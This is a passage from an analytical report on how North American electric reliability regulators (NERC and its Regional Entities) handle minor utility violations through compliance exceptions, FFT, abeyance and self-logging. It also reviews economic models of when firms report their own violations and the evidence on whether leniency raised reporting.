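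Suppose instead that the 20-day delay affected a patch for a server that operators use to open and close circuit breakers across the region, and that the flaw would let an attacker take control of the server remotely. The potential harm would be much greater, so the Regional Entity would probably rate the risk as moderate and use FFT. If criminals were already exploiting the flaw at other companies and could have reached the server, the Regional Entity might rate the risk as serious, and the utility would face a Notice of Penalty.

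The utility could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody attacked the server, just as four uneventful minutes did not excuse the disabled relays. Retiring the server in June would not help either. But if the utility could show that its firewall had blocked the only route to the flaw throughout those 20 days, the risk might be minimal again. It would need records of the firewall's settings at the time, because an engineer's belief that the firewall would have stopped an attack would be an assumption.

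The patch might instead have been late because only the vendor's technicians could install it and they cancelled the appointment. In its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), the Regional Entity ReliabilityFirst told utilities that they should document such delays and their efforts to find an alternative. It said that evidence of an early attempt to schedule the work can be a significant factor when regulators evaluate a case. Such evidence might keep a borderline case on a lenient track. But a vendor's delay is a weaker excuse for a late patch than for many other missed deadlines, because the utility could have complied by writing a dated plan before 5 April.

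The case would be worse if nobody was responsible for tracking patches on this type of workstation and the utility had missed the deadline on 60 of them. Even if each workstation were unimportant, the utility would have no working process for patching them, so the case would probably move from a compliance exception to FFT. If a manager altered the records to show that the technician had installed the patch on 4 April, the case would involve deliberate misconduct and belong in a full Notice of Penalty.

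Suppose the utility never noticed the mistake and an auditor found it in November, but the workstation, the delay and the typing error were the same. Discovery by an auditor does not in itself prevent the Regional Entity from using a compliance exception.

But the auditor would want to know why the utility had missed the problem for more than six months. If the employee who runs the monthly comparison had been ill in April and nobody had filled in, the violation may still look like an isolated slip. If the utility had no such comparison at all, the auditor would probably check other patches and might find more late ones. The case would then move to a different track because of what the auditor had learned about the process. If the case ended in a penalty, the utility would also have lost its credit for self-reporting.

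Finally, suppose the utility had received a compliance exception for another late patch two years earlier. The Regional Entity would have to consider whether the utility still deserved lenient treatment. If the first patch was late because the software company had moved its announcements to a new website, the two cases have little in common, and a second compliance exception would be reasonable. But if the first case also came from a mistyped date, and the utility had promised to automate the due dates but never did, the Regional Entity would have good grounds to move the case to FFT or seek a penalty, because the automation could have prevented the second violation.

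NERC confirmed in 2025 that a violation similar in conduct or cause to an earlier one can lead to a harsher enforcement track or a larger penalty. It also reported that fewer than 16% of moderate-risk and serious-risk cases over the previous five years had an aggravating history of this kind. That figure excludes minimal-risk cases, so it doesn't show how often utilities repeat minimal-risk violations.

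### Shorter records for minimal-risk cases

Regulators often take much longer to close a minor violation than the utility takes to fix it. Compliance exceptions took an average of more than 16 months from the first report until NERC submitted them to FERC, according to NERC's 2024 filing. Utilities had fixed 43% of all violations before reporting them, and fixed another 32% within six months of the report.

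NERC attributed much of the delay to questions that had accumulated over the years. When NERC or FERC staff asked about an unusual detail in one case, Regional Entities often asked the same question in later cases, whether or not it was relevant. The records behind compliance exceptions kept growing, even though these exceptions were supposed to reduce paperwork.

In November 2024, NERC said it would introduce shorter templates for these cases. They would cover largely what a good self-report should already include, so the main change is that Regional Entities should stop asking for details they do not need. For the late patch on the workstation, a Regional Entity would need to know what the machine could do and how the utility protected it, but probably not the layout of the whole network.

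NERC said this would not require changing its Rules of Procedure. Regional Entities would continue to investigate each case, analyse its cause and check the utility's history, and FERC would keep its 60-day review. At a FERC conference, Jim Robb, NERC's president when it announced the plan, had floated the bolder idea of checking only a sample of minimal-risk violations, perhaps one in 10 at first and later one in 25. Under the plan NERC adopted, FERC still receives every compliance exception each month.

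NERC ultimately aims for an average of 180 days, but it left the date for reaching that target to later discussions with its board and the Regional Entities. NERC and the Regional Entities reduced the number of open cases from 2024 and earlier by nearly 18% in the first half of 2025. In the west, WECC processed 41% of its aged cases and 45% of its new ones during 2025.

The shorter format is probably an improvement if staff describe the cause properly. A regulator learns little from a case that is 16 months old, and a utility with dozens of open cases has to keep answering questions about problems it has already fixed. However, outside reviewers will have less evidence for questioning a Regional Entity's judgment. NERC offered to let them sample cases and verify the findings, but this would help only if they look at the underlying evidence as well as the summary.

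### Holding potential violations in abeyance

NERC's 2024 plan also introduced abeyance periods, a form of leniency that applies before a case exists. For a set time after certain new standards take effect, Regional Entities will not identify a potential noncompliance or take enforcement action if the utility tried to comply in good faith. The standard is still binding, and Regional Entities can still monitor how utilities apply it.

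The purpose is to get new standards written faster. Utilities vote on proposed standards, and according to NERC they often resist wording that might expose them to violations. NERC hopes they will accept a new rule sooner if honest mistakes during its first months do not count against them. NERC can then use what it learns from those mistakes to improve the rule.

NERC said it would consider abeyance for high-priority standards that are new or heavily revised and that involve new technology, high technical complexity or a problem without agreed best practices. It would set the length of the abeyance period separately for each standard and put the terms in an informational section of the standard that the industry does not vote on.

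NERC and the Regional Entities had published guidance on how abeyance works by February 2026. The first standard with a recommended abeyance period is EOP-012-3, which covers preparing power plants for extreme cold, and a NERC manager stressed that abeyance is only for rare circumstances, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Compliance Director Clarifies New Abeyance Rule* (2026).

To use abeyance, a utility in the west sends WECC a completed template and explains why it acted in good faith. *Abeyance*, a set of slides for utilities by Crews, lists five principles that define good faith: the utility must intend to comply; follow the implementation plan and consider any official guidance; communicate openly; document its efforts; and avoid wilful neglect. Under the cold-weather standard, the protection covers requirements that depend on calculating an extreme cold temperature for each generating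 unit. A company could show good faith by providing its method, data and assumptions, and the controls it used to check the result.

A utility that did not act in good faith loses the protection. The Regional Entity can then treat the problem as an ordinary potential noncompliance, and can also consider the utility's conduct when deciding how closely to monitor it.

NERC's main example of why abeyance would help comes from CIP-014, the standard on physical attacks, although the first use is outside the CIP standards. CIP-014 requires certain utilities to assess which of their substations are critical. NERC found that utilities did this inconsistently, and some used inadequate technical studies, because the requirement did not specify what an assessment should include. NERC started a project to rewrite the requirement, but the resulting violations still had to go through enforcement in the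 meantime. With an abeyance period, NERC could have found the same flaw without processing those violations.

This argument is good where the rule itself is to blame, but less convincing where a utility used a vague rule as an excuse to do less work. A regulator may struggle to tell the two cases apart. FERC rejected the phrase "identify, assess, and correct" in 2013 as too vague to enforce, and "good faith" is vague too. But abeyance lasts for a limited time, and NERC plans to track the problems that come to light, so regulators should still be able to see whether the same problem keeps occurring.

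NERC has also made allowances for equipment difficulties under a new standard. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) describes a guide on enforcement discretion for PRC-029-1, which requires solar plants, batteries and similar generators to stay connected during grid disturbances. The guide covers equipment design and responds to industry-wide constraints.

Neither arrangement would cover the utility with the late patch, because the patching deadline is well established and the violation was caused by a mistyped date, not by a vague rule or a shortage of equipment.

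## Which utilities may log their own violations?

Any utility can apply to log its minimal-risk violations instead of reporting each one separately. A Regional Entity approves only utilities that can show they are good at finding, assessing and fixing their own mistakes. It then presumes that each violation they log will be resolved as a compliance exception.

### Applying to join

The process differs slightly between regions. In Texas, the utility completes a template about its internal controls, attaches any relevant procedures and emails everything to the Regional Entity, which can ask for more information (Petak and Tamayo, *Self-Logging*, 2023). Regional Entities have committed to finishing their reviews within 90 days, according to NERC's *Self-Logging Program User Guide* (2018).

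The review tests the utility's ability to "identify, assess, and correct" violations. FERC had rejected that phrase as too vague for the CIP standards, but the vagueness matters less here because a regulator examines the utility's actual procedures before relying on them.

A utility has to show how it finds violations, how it checks whether the same failure occurred elsewhere, and how it decides that a near miss was not a violation. It also has to show how it rates risk, traces root causes and tests whether earlier repairs worked. Senior managers should be involved in evaluating and correcting violations. NERC's checklist of possible evidence includes internal audit schedules, an organisation chart showing who is responsible for compliance, and policies that take compliance into account in pay and promotion.

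The Regional Entity also considers its own experience with the utility. ReliabilityFirst's *Request to Participate in Self-logging Program* lists the utility's compliance history, its record of self-reporting and timely repairs, and its cooperation in earlier cases. NERC suggests looking at how many follow-up questions the Regional Entity had to ask about past self-reports, so filing good ordinary reports can help a utility qualify.

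According to its *Self-Logging Program* page, the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), another Regional Entity, may limit self-logging to certain standards or requirements and gives reasons for granting or denying an application.

### What a log entry contains

In 2015, NERC told FERC that a log entry should contain at least as much information as an ordinary self-report and its mitigation plan. The entry must also justify the minimal-risk rating. NERC wants utilities to log each violation when they find it and let the Regional Entity combine similar ones later.

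One of NERC's model entries involves a background check. Utilities must renew these checks every seven years for anyone who can enter protected areas unescorted. One employee's check expired within a week of her receiving access. The monthly review missed this, and for about three days she could enter 45 protected areas without a current check.

The risk is rated as minimal in the entry because she had worked for the company for 13 years, had up-to-date security training and could not log in to the protected systems. The entry also records that she did not enter any of the areas during those days, but this shows only that no harm occurred, while the other facts are relevant to what could have happened. To prevent a repeat, the utility changed its procedures so that compliance staff would be told about anyone given access with less than six months left on a check.

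Log entries often don't explain the cause of a violation well enough. Petak and Tamayo list several common faults, including giving "human error" as the only cause, leaving out information about the violation's discovery, and lacking preventive measures. NERC advises utilities to keep asking why. If a contractor has a key he should not have, taking it away deals only with the symptom. The utility might find that the site controls its keys poorly because it still uses an old system inherited in a merger, and then it has to ask why nobody replaced that system.

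### What defeats the presumption

The presumption in favour of a compliance exception covers only minimal-risk violations, and the Regional Entity can reject it if the facts contradict it. NERC also excludes the kinds of violation it treats as most serious, such as systemic failures and deliberate misconduct, and any violation that involves loss of power to customers or contact between power lines and vegetation.

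Texas RE is stricter about borderline cases. Utilities there may not log a violation if reasonable experts could disagree about its risk, or if it has the same root cause as an earlier one and the earlier repair should have prevented it. Many similar entries within a short period can also make a utility ineligible. Under NERC's guide, a utility that is unsure about a violation's risk should consult its Regional Entity or file an ordinary self-report.

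The hypothetical utility that installed a patch on one workstation 20 days late because of a mistyped date could log the violation. It could not have logged it if it had missed the deadline on 60 workstations because nobody was responsible for patching them. That failure would be systemic.

### How regulators check the log

New participants submit their logs at least every three months, and the Regional Entity can later extend the interval to six months. Texas RE used a six-month schedule in 2023 but now asks for logs quarterly, according to its website.

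The Regional Entity reviews every entry to decide whether the description is sufficient, the minimal-risk rating is reasonable and the repairs are adequate. Horton, in *Self-Reporting Best Practices*, tells Texas utilities that staff presume a log is accurate and complete but still analyse it as usual, and will reuse the utility's own wording if it covers everything. Accepted entries become compliance exceptions and go through the usual 60-day review.

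In most cases, the utility keeps the evidence instead of sending it with the entry. The Regional Entity can ask for it when checking a sample of completed repairs. The utility can discard the evidence once the Regional Entity has verified the repair or the 18-month retention period is over. That period starts when the repair is completed or when the utility is notified of compliance exception treatment, whichever is later.

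A reviewer can catch some mistakes from the written entry alone. Another of NERC's model entries, published as an example of a robust description, concerns a default account that was missing from a utility's inventory. According to the entry, the utility discovered the account in December 2016, four months after it ended the violation by adding the account to the inventory. At least one of those dates must be wrong. To catch a date that was wrong but plausible, a reviewer would need the underlying records.

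If an entry is inadequate, the Regional Entity can ask for a correction, move the case to another track, or narrow or withdraw the utility's self-logging privilege. It can also start formal enforcement if the utility did not make a good-faith effort, for example if the utility knew or should have known that it was understating the risk or that its repair could not work.

A utility can also lose the privilege without being dishonest. NERC allows a Regional Entity to withdraw it if the utility's risk ratings are unsupported. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024) give the example of a utility that routinely reports violations as minimal risk when they turn out to be more serious. A pattern of unfinished repairs or poor record-keeping is also a ground for withdrawal.

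### How much time logging saves

A log entry takes nearly as much thought as a self-report, and it may take nearly as much writing, since both use the same form in Align, the regulators' online system. The utility saves effort mainly after it submits the entry, because it usually has no evidence to upload and fewer questions to answer.

Self-logged cases also close much sooner. In Texas, they took an average of 87 days to process in 2022, compared with 544 for self-reported ones. The 2021 averages were 67 and 488 days. At the 2022 averages, if the utility with the late patch included it in a log submitted at the end of June, the case would close in late September. If it filed a self-report in mid-May instead, the case would stay open until November of the following year.

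The comparison exaggerates the benefit of logging, because ordinary self-reports include more serious violations, which take longer to investigate. In 2018, NERC made a fairer comparison by looking only at compliance exceptions. Those that came from logs took about a third as long as the others, even counting the wait between quarterly submissions. Some of that difference probably comes from the participants, since NERC accepts utilities that already describe and fix their violations well.

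### Who takes part

*Self-logging Program*, a 2025 fact sheet from WECC, lists 25 participants in the western region. They include Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, which are among the largest utilities in the country, as well as the municipal utilities of Redding, California, and Farmington, New Mexico. About half are public bodies, such as cities and irrigation districts. A renewable energy company and California's grid operator also participate.

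Logs account for 34% of the violations that reach WECC. The 25 participants' share of all violations is probably higher, because they must report anything above minimal risk separately. Large companies have more equipment and staff subject to the rules, and companies with good controls find more of their own mistakes, so a higher share does not necessarily mean that the participants comply less well than other utilities.

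The programme has evidently grown. By November 2018, more than three years after it began, regulators across the continent had processed only about 250 logged violations. RTO Insider's *NERC Extends Self-logging, Deferments Through Dec* reports that NERC temporarily expanded the programme during the COVID-19 pandemic and later extended the expansion through December 2020.

### What NERC's reviews found

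NERC's staff reviewed the programme in 2016 and concluded that the Regional Entities were generally running it successfully and consistently, and that participants had helped regulators better understand the risk from violations. NERC then surveyed participants and other utilities that might qualify, and wrote its user guide partly in response to their suggestions.

In the guide, NERC reported that Regional Entities had rated only a small number of logged violations as more than minimal risk. It also found no moderate-risk or serious-risk violation that resulted from a utility's failure to fix a logged one. This is encouraging, but 250 cases is a small sample for detecting a rare event, and the test would miss a utility that kept repeating the same minimal-risk violation.

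In the annual review that preceded the guide, FERC staff agreed with the risk rating in 124 of 126 logged cases. Regional Entities had already accepted these violations as minimal risk, so the result reflects the combined judgment of the utility and the Regional Entity and doesn't show how often the utility's first judgment was right.

NERC listed another review of self-logging among its activities for the first half of 2025, but its mid-year report did not describe any findings.

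### Should trust depend on a utility's controls?

The main argument for self-logging is that a regulator should spend less time on companies that have proved they can police themselves. If a utility reliably finds and fixes small violations, a long investigation of each one adds little.

One objection is that this favours large utilities. A company with a compliance department can easily produce audit schedules and organisation charts, but a small town's utility may have one employee handling compliance alongside other duties. The benefits also grow with size. Applying takes a similar amount of work whether a utility has two minor violations a year or 50, but the utility with two has much less to gain.

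NERC says that any utility can apply and that the review adapts to the applicant. The checklist can be shortened for a particular utility, and Regional Entities use information they already have where possible and are supposed to help interested utilities improve their controls. Redding and Farmington are on WECC's list, so smaller utilities can qualify, but we would need to know who applied and who was turned down to tell whether they have the same chance as large ones. In 2015 FERC told NERC to include the numbers of applicants and successful applicants in its annual reports, along with information on the quality of the logs.

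Another objection is that the utility judges the risk first and has an interest in calling it minimal. A utility also describes the risk in an ordinary self-report, but a log entry starts with a presumption in the utility's favour and usually arrives without evidence. Regulators answer that the Regional Entity still reviews every entry and can withdraw the privilege from a utility that abuses it. This should deter utilities from understating risk if the Regional Entity checks enough of the underlying evidence to notice.

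The formal review takes place before a utility joins, but good controls can deteriorate later, for instance when experienced staff leave. If the utility becomes worse at finding violations, its log will get shorter, which could look like better compliance. An audit could reveal the difference, but WECC counts self-logging in a utility's favour when it plans how closely to monitor it. If this leads to fewer or narrower audits, regulators will be less likely to notice weakened controls.

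## When does it pay a firm to report itself?

Reporting a violation pays when it costs the firm less than staying silent would on average. For serious violations, a regulator can usually arrange this by offering a large enough discount on the penalty. This is harder for minor violations, because a utility that reports a late patch has to write up the case, while one that stays silent may escape a penalty even if an auditor finds the violation. A firm also has to know about a violation before it can report it, and looking for violations has its own costs and risks.

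Economists have studied self-reporting since at least the 1980s, often in the context of pollution. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) presents an early model of a firm whose regulator cannot perfectly enforce either the pollution limits or the duty to report emissions.

### A small certain penalty instead of a large uncertain one

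The basic condition comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A firm that has broken a rule can report itself and pay a penalty, *r*. If it stays silent, the regulator discovers the violation with probability *p* and charges a larger penalty, *F*. A firm that wants to minimise its average cost will report if

*r* ≤ *pF*

If *F* is $100,000 and the regulator discovers one violation in ten, a firm that stays silent pays $10,000 per violation on average. It will therefore report if the penalty for a reported violation is $10,000 or less.

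A firm that confesses pays $10,000 instead of $100,000, but this 90% discount doesn't weaken deterrence. When a firm decides whether to break a rule, or how much to spend on avoiding accidents, it considers what a violation would cost. A one-in-ten chance of paying $100,000 averages out to the same amount as a certain $10,000, so the same firms break the rule with or without self-reporting. The regulator saves money because it no longer has to investigate the firms that confess, and a firm that dislikes risk is better off with a known bill. Kaplow and Shavell proved that any enforcement scheme without self-reporting can be replaced by one that has it, produces the same behaviour and costs less to enforce. The economist Arun Malik, working independently, published a similar analysis of pollution in 1993, which also found that a regulator can save money by not auditing firms that confess.

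The less likely the regulator is to discover violations itself, the larger the discount it has to offer. If it would have discovered half of all violations, *r* could be as high as $50,000, but it has to forgive nearly the whole penalty if it would have discovered almost none.

Regulators still need to inspect firms under self-reporting, because a firm that stays silent faces no penalty if *p* is zero. In Kaplow and Shavell's version with several kinds of violation, some more harmful than others, the regulator should inspect most often the firms that report nothing. It should inspect firms that report minor violations less often, and need not inspect those that admit the most serious ones and pay the highest penalty. It must still inspect some firms that report minor violations, because a firm with a more serious violation could otherwise report a minor one to avoid inspection. The same applies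 to self-logging, because a log full of convincing minimal-risk entries is not evidence that the utility has no serious violations.

Self-reporting can also lead to earlier repairs. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) argues that a firm that hides a violation cleans up only when the regulator catches it, while a firm that reports can start at once. This argument is strong for violations such as chemical leaks, where the clean-up is expensive and perhaps hard to conceal. It is weaker for a late patch, because a utility can install it without telling anyone, and utilities often fix violations before reporting them.

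### What changes when the reported penalty is zero

Compliance exceptions and FFT set *r* at zero, which is more generous than the optimum in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where *r* equals *pF*. A lower *r* would still bring in the reports, but it would give firms less reason to avoid violations. For example, a utility has less reason to buy software that tracks patch deadlines if a missed deadline costs it only the repair and the paperwork. The economists Guerrero and Innes found signs of this in American pollution data, where limited immunity for firms that audited themselves tended to reduce toxic pollution but sweeping immunity increased it.

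Low penalties do not always lead to more violations. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, tried to explain why so many firms obeyed pollution limits when the expected penalties were low. They added a duty to report and a regulator with enforcement power to the usual model, and found that lower fines could lead more firms to comply under plausible conditions. A likely reason is that a firm facing a low fine will admit a violation more readily, and the regulator can then make it stop. This fits the lenient tracks fairly well, since a utility has to fix the problem to benefit from them. But it works only if firms report honestly, so false reports must still have consequences.

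Kaplow and Shavell also doubted that every minor violation is worth reporting. Somebody has to process each report, and for the least harmful acts this may cost more than it saves. In their example, if drivers reported improper left turns, the police would have to handle many trivial confessions and would still need almost as many officers watching the roads. Regional Entities likewise have to process reports and still carry out audits. But a Regional Entity can also learn from a series of minor reports that a utility's procedures are failing, a benefit that Kaplow and Shavell's model does not include.

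### Looking for violations is a separate decision

Kaplow and Shavell assumed in their model that a firm knows what it has done, although they acknowledged that real firms sometimes do not. The utility with the forgotten badge learned of its lapse only because it had paid a clerk to compare its staff and badge lists.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that strict liability can discourage firms from looking for their employees' offences. It makes a company responsible for those offences however hard it tried to prevent them. If the company investigates and finds one, it increases its own chance of punishment.

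Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed this by separating preventive measures, which make a violation harder to commit, from policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make discovery and punishment more likely. In the badge example, software that cancels a badge automatically is preventive, while the clerk's comparison is policing. Strict liability works well for prevention, because fewer violations mean fewer penalties, but its effect on policing is mixed. Monitoring may deter some violations, but it also exposes the firm to penalties for the rest. Arlen and Kraakman were mainly concerned with deliberate wrongdoing by employees, but they said that their basic conclusions also apply to unintentional violations if liability is strict.

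Reporting a violation can expose a firm to fines, as the Coors Brewing Company learned in Colorado. Coors carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, without which the state would never have known about the emissions. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model in which a firm decides whether to search for a problem and then whether to repair it.

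To illustrate their model with invented figures, suppose a hidden violation will do $30,000 of harm. The regulator has a 15% chance of discovering it if the firm has never looked for it, and a 30% chance if the firm has, because a search leaves documents behind and more employees know about the problem. If the fine is $100,000, a firm that has looked but then does nothing expects to pay $30,000, which equals the harm.

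If the repair costs $20,000, a firm that knows about the violation will make the repair, since the expected fine is $30,000. But a firm that has never looked expects to pay only $15,000. It does better not to search, because searching would lead it to spend $20,000 on the repair, plus the cost of the search. Society loses $10,000 as a result, less whatever the search would have cost.

If the repair costs $40,000 instead, the firm would not fix the violation even after finding it, and the search would only have doubled its expected fine. This case matters less for utilities, because the CIP standards do not let them decide that compliance is too expensive.

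Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, used similar reasoning to criticise the federal sentencing guidelines for companies, which offer lower fines to those that have compliance programmes, report their own crimes and cooperate. She argued that the reductions are often too small to offset the greater chance of punishment, especially for large companies whose managers took part in the crime. She cited evidence that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before, which suggests that the discounts did little to improve detection or reporting.

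### Penalty rules that reward a search

Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed four ways to restore the motive to search. The simplest is to base the fine on whether the firm looked. In the example, the regulator would keep the $100,000 fine for firms that had searched and charge $200,000 to those that had not. Both would then expect to pay $30,000, so a firm would no longer save money by not looking. But a regulator often can't tell how hard a firm has looked, although the review for self-logging gives Regional Entities some idea.

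The regulator could also infer whether a firm searched from how the violation came to light. Suppose that when the regulator catches a firm, it finds a revealing internal document 70% of the time if the firm searched and 20% of the time if it did not. The document is then a sign that the firm searched. If the regulator fines the firm $40,000 when it finds such a document and $240,000 when it does not, both kinds of firm again expect to pay $30,000. (Pfaff and Sanchirico put the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but their equations require four-thirds, as used here.) This rule would be odd to defend in public, because firms would pay less when the regulator had written proof that they knew about the problem.

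The third rule, which comes closest to ordinary credit for self-reporting, sets the fine at $30,000 for a violation that the firm discloses and $200,000 for one that it does not. A firm that found a violation and kept quiet would have a 30% chance of paying $200,000, or $60,000 on average, so it discloses. A firm that did not search would pay $30,000 on average and gains nothing by not looking.

Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that this rule depends on truthful reports. A firm might disclose only its less serious violations, hoping the regulator will leave it alone, or even invent a moderate one as a distraction. They also doubted that disclosure saves as much enforcement money as other economists had suggested. The regulator must keep its inspectors so that the threat of inspection stays credible. Some firms will also reasonably decide that searching for their own violations isn't worth the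 cost. They will have nothing to disclose, so the regulator will still have to inspect them.

The last proposal is an extra fine for violations that the firm would have repaired if it had known about them. This rule punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually treats a firm more harshly for knowing about a problem and ignoring it. The regulator must know roughly what the repair would have cost, which is difficult for a chemical plant but easy for most minor CIP violations, since disabling a badge or installing a patch costs very little. A Regional Entity applies a similar idea when it treats a violation more severely because the utility had no means of noticing it.

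Arlen and Kraakman preferred high penalties, reduced for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Unlike NERC's lenient tracks, their scheme would still impose a substantial penalty on a firm that did all three, to give it a reason to prevent violations as well as find them.

### The cost of writing up a minor violation

Kaplow and Shavell assumed in their basic model that reporting is free apart from the penalty. For a minor violation, the main cost to the firm may be the staff time it spends documenting the case. Call this cost *d*. A firm that reports pays *r* + *d*. If it stays silent and the regulator discovers the violation, it pays the penalty and also has to document the case. It should therefore report if

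*r* + *d* ≤ *p*(*F* + *d*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reported violation carries no penalty, documenting a case costs $5,000, and an unreported violation has a 10% chance of being discovered. Reporting then costs the firm $5,000, while staying silent costs an average of $500 for documentation plus one-tenth of *F*, the penalty if the violation is discovered. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if *F* is more than $45,000.

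The table shows the smallest penalty for an unreported violation that makes reporting worthwhile, again assuming that reported violations carry no penalty.

| Chance of discovery | Documentation costs $1,000 | Documentation costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19,000 | $95,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| 25% | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $5,000 |

If a utility expected to pay $6,000, about the average for NERC's early penalties, and documentation cost $5,000, reporting would save it money only if the chance of discovery were at least 45%. An auditor who checks a sample of patches from the past few years probably has a lower chance than that of finding a particular late patch.

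The regulator therefore has to make reporting cheap as well as forgive the penalty, which is a good argument for shorter templates and self-logging. At a 10% chance of discovery, cutting the documentation cost from $5,000 to $1,000 has the same effect on the firm's decision as raising the penalty for an unreported violation from $9,000 to $45,000.

The cost of documentation also acts as a small fine, mainly on honest firms. A utility that reports every violation pays it every time, while one that stays silent pays it only when an auditor finds a violation.

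### When silence carries no penalty either

The condition becomes much harder to meet if violations found by auditors also carry no penalty, as can happen under compliance exceptions. Both *r* and *F* are then zero, so the firm compares *d* with *pd*, and silence is cheaper unless discovery is certain. Any motive to report has to come from something other than the ordinary penalty.

One possible reason to report is to avoid punishment for concealment. A utility has no duty to report a violation unprompted, but if a Regional Entity asks for a self-certification, the utility must admit any violation it knows about or lie. If one in 20 concealed violations that regulators discovered led to a $1 million penalty for deliberate misconduct, the average penalty would be $50,000, enough to make reporting worthwhile in the $5,000 example.

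The maximum penalty rises each day a violation continues, which mainly gives a utility a reason to fix the problem, since a repair ends the violation whether or not the utility reports it.

A record of self-reports can count in a utility's favour, but each report could also make the next similar violation look like a repeat. A hidden violation leaves no such record. Suppose reporting raises a utility's expected future costs by $2,000. The real value of *r* is then $2,000 instead of zero, and the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from $45,000 to $65,000.

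Lighter audits may be the most promising motive, because the utility can benefit even if the regulator would never have found the violation. If a good reporting record leads to fewer or narrower audits, and each report saves the utility $4,500 as a result, reporting pays even when *F* is zero. A penalty would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, since a utility that stays silent has only a one-in-ten chance of paying it. But lighter audits also reduce *p*, so a regulator that grants them too freely will make it safer for utilities to stop reporting later.

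### Could a duty to report backfire?

A regulator could instead require firms to report their violations. This would give it grounds to penalise firms that fail to report, but a firm can only report violations it knows about. If the duty makes it riskier for a firm to know about a violation, some firms may look less carefully.

Firms may also comply with the duty to report but distort what they report. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, studied this in a different setting, where competing banks share information about possible money launderers. Each bank sees only some of the relevant transactions, so sharing would help all of them detect crime. But a bank that flags a customer bears the cost of handling the case and may lose business, so it has a reason to understate the risk. The combined information can then be less accurate than the banks'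 own honest estimates, and the banks still have to pay for the system.

Ni and colleagues write in their abstract that mandatory sharing without suitable incentives can be worse than no sharing, but in the introduction they make this claim about voluntary sharing instead. Their simulation, which used 1.4 million synthetic transactions, does not show a mandate doing harm. Mandatory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, slightly more than the 54% achieved with no sharing. A system that credited banks for reports that later proved accurate achieved 87%.

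The findings do not apply directly to utilities, which would be reporting their own violations rather than their customers' behaviour. But a utility required to report could still describe a moderate risk as minimal, or mention one late patch when there were ten, so rewarding accuracy would help here too. Regional Entities already do something similar when they withdraw self-logging from utilities whose risk ratings turn out to be wrong.

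### What the calculation leaves out

Utilities report or log most known violations themselves. The calculation above doesn't easily explain this if minor violations found by auditors usually cost a utility nothing. Nobody can count the violations that stay hidden, so this record doesn't prove that utilities are candid, but they clearly report many violations even when the direct financial benefit is small.

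A company may report itself because it cannot be sure its employees will keep quiet. If six people know about a missed deadline, any of them could mention it to an auditor, perhaps after leaving on bad terms. The same risk can also make the company reluctant to investigate. Pfaff and Sanchirico noted that people in industry gave whistle-blowing as one reason why investigating increases the chance of detection.

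The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, a technician who fears discipline might hide a late patch from the compliance department, leaving the company unable to choose whether to report it. Arlen and Kraakman assumed that firms maximise profits, and suggested separate incentives for managers and employees whose interests differ from the firm's. Many utilities belong to cities or other public bodies and have no shareholders. Their compliance staff may report violations because they consider it part of the job, without estimating the chance of discovery.

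Finally, the model covers one violation at a time, but a utility deals with the same Regional Entity for many years. If its staff discover that a utility has been hiding violations, they may examine its later cases more closely. If this added $2,000 of work to each of the next 25 cases, the total of $50,000 would make reporting worthwhile in the example, even without a penalty. A small utility with two more cases would lose only $4,000, so future dealings give it much less reason to report.

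## Did lenient treatment make utilities report more?

There is no clear sign that lenient treatment made utilities report more. During the first year of Find, Fix, Track and Report (FFT), self-reports definitely rose in only three of the eight regions. Utilities now find a larger share of known violations than they did in 2011, but that share would also rise if auditors found fewer violations.

### What regulators expected

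When NERC announced FFT in August 2011, it said one of its aims was to encourage more self-reports. Six months later, NERC's director of enforcement presented FFT as an incentive for utilities to identify and fix problems faster (Lotterhos 2012, *NERC's Compliance Enforcement Initiative*).

In its 2012 order, FERC said it did not want FFT to give utilities a reason to be less vigilant in their internal reviews and self-reporting. It therefore told NERC to report after a year on whether FFT had changed the number of self-reports.

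### The first year in eight regions

NERC sent its answer in March 2013, and FERC summarised it that June. Self-reports had fallen slightly in Florida, the Northeast and Texas, but had risen in the Midwest, the Southeast and ReliabilityFirst's area around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic. The Regional Entities for the West and the Southwest Power Pool reported no increase, which could mean that self-reports held steady or fell. FERC's order gives no counts, so readers can't tell how large the increases were.

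NERC's explanation was that many utilities had stopped making the mistakes common when a programme is new. This may be why reports fell in some regions, but it does not explain why they rose in others. FERC said only that many factors affect the number of self-reports in a region, and that NERC should continue its outreach.

These results are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of leniency, but the test is weak. All eight Regional Entities were using the new formats by February 2012, according to Lotterhos, so no region was left on the old system for comparison. If FFT made utilities 10% more likely to report a violation while growing experience led to 10% fewer violations, the number of reports would have barely changed.

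FFT also changed incentives fairly little, because average penalties were already low before it and an FFT case still counted in the utility's compliance history. The first-year results therefore don't rule out that a larger reward would have brought in more reports.

The Regional Entities' accounts provide some evidence against FERC's worry. If FFT had made utilities much less vigilant, reports would probably have fallen sharply in several regions, but the three Regional Entities that reported a fall described it as slight.

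### The share that utilities find themselves

NERC has published several figures for the share of violations that utilities identify, but it has not always counted the same thing. The share was 70% in 2011. It was still about 70% in March 2013, a year and a half after FFT began, according to National Law Review's *NERC Submits Compliance Filing and Report on the Compliance Enforcement Initiative* (2013). Later figures are higher.

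| Period | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
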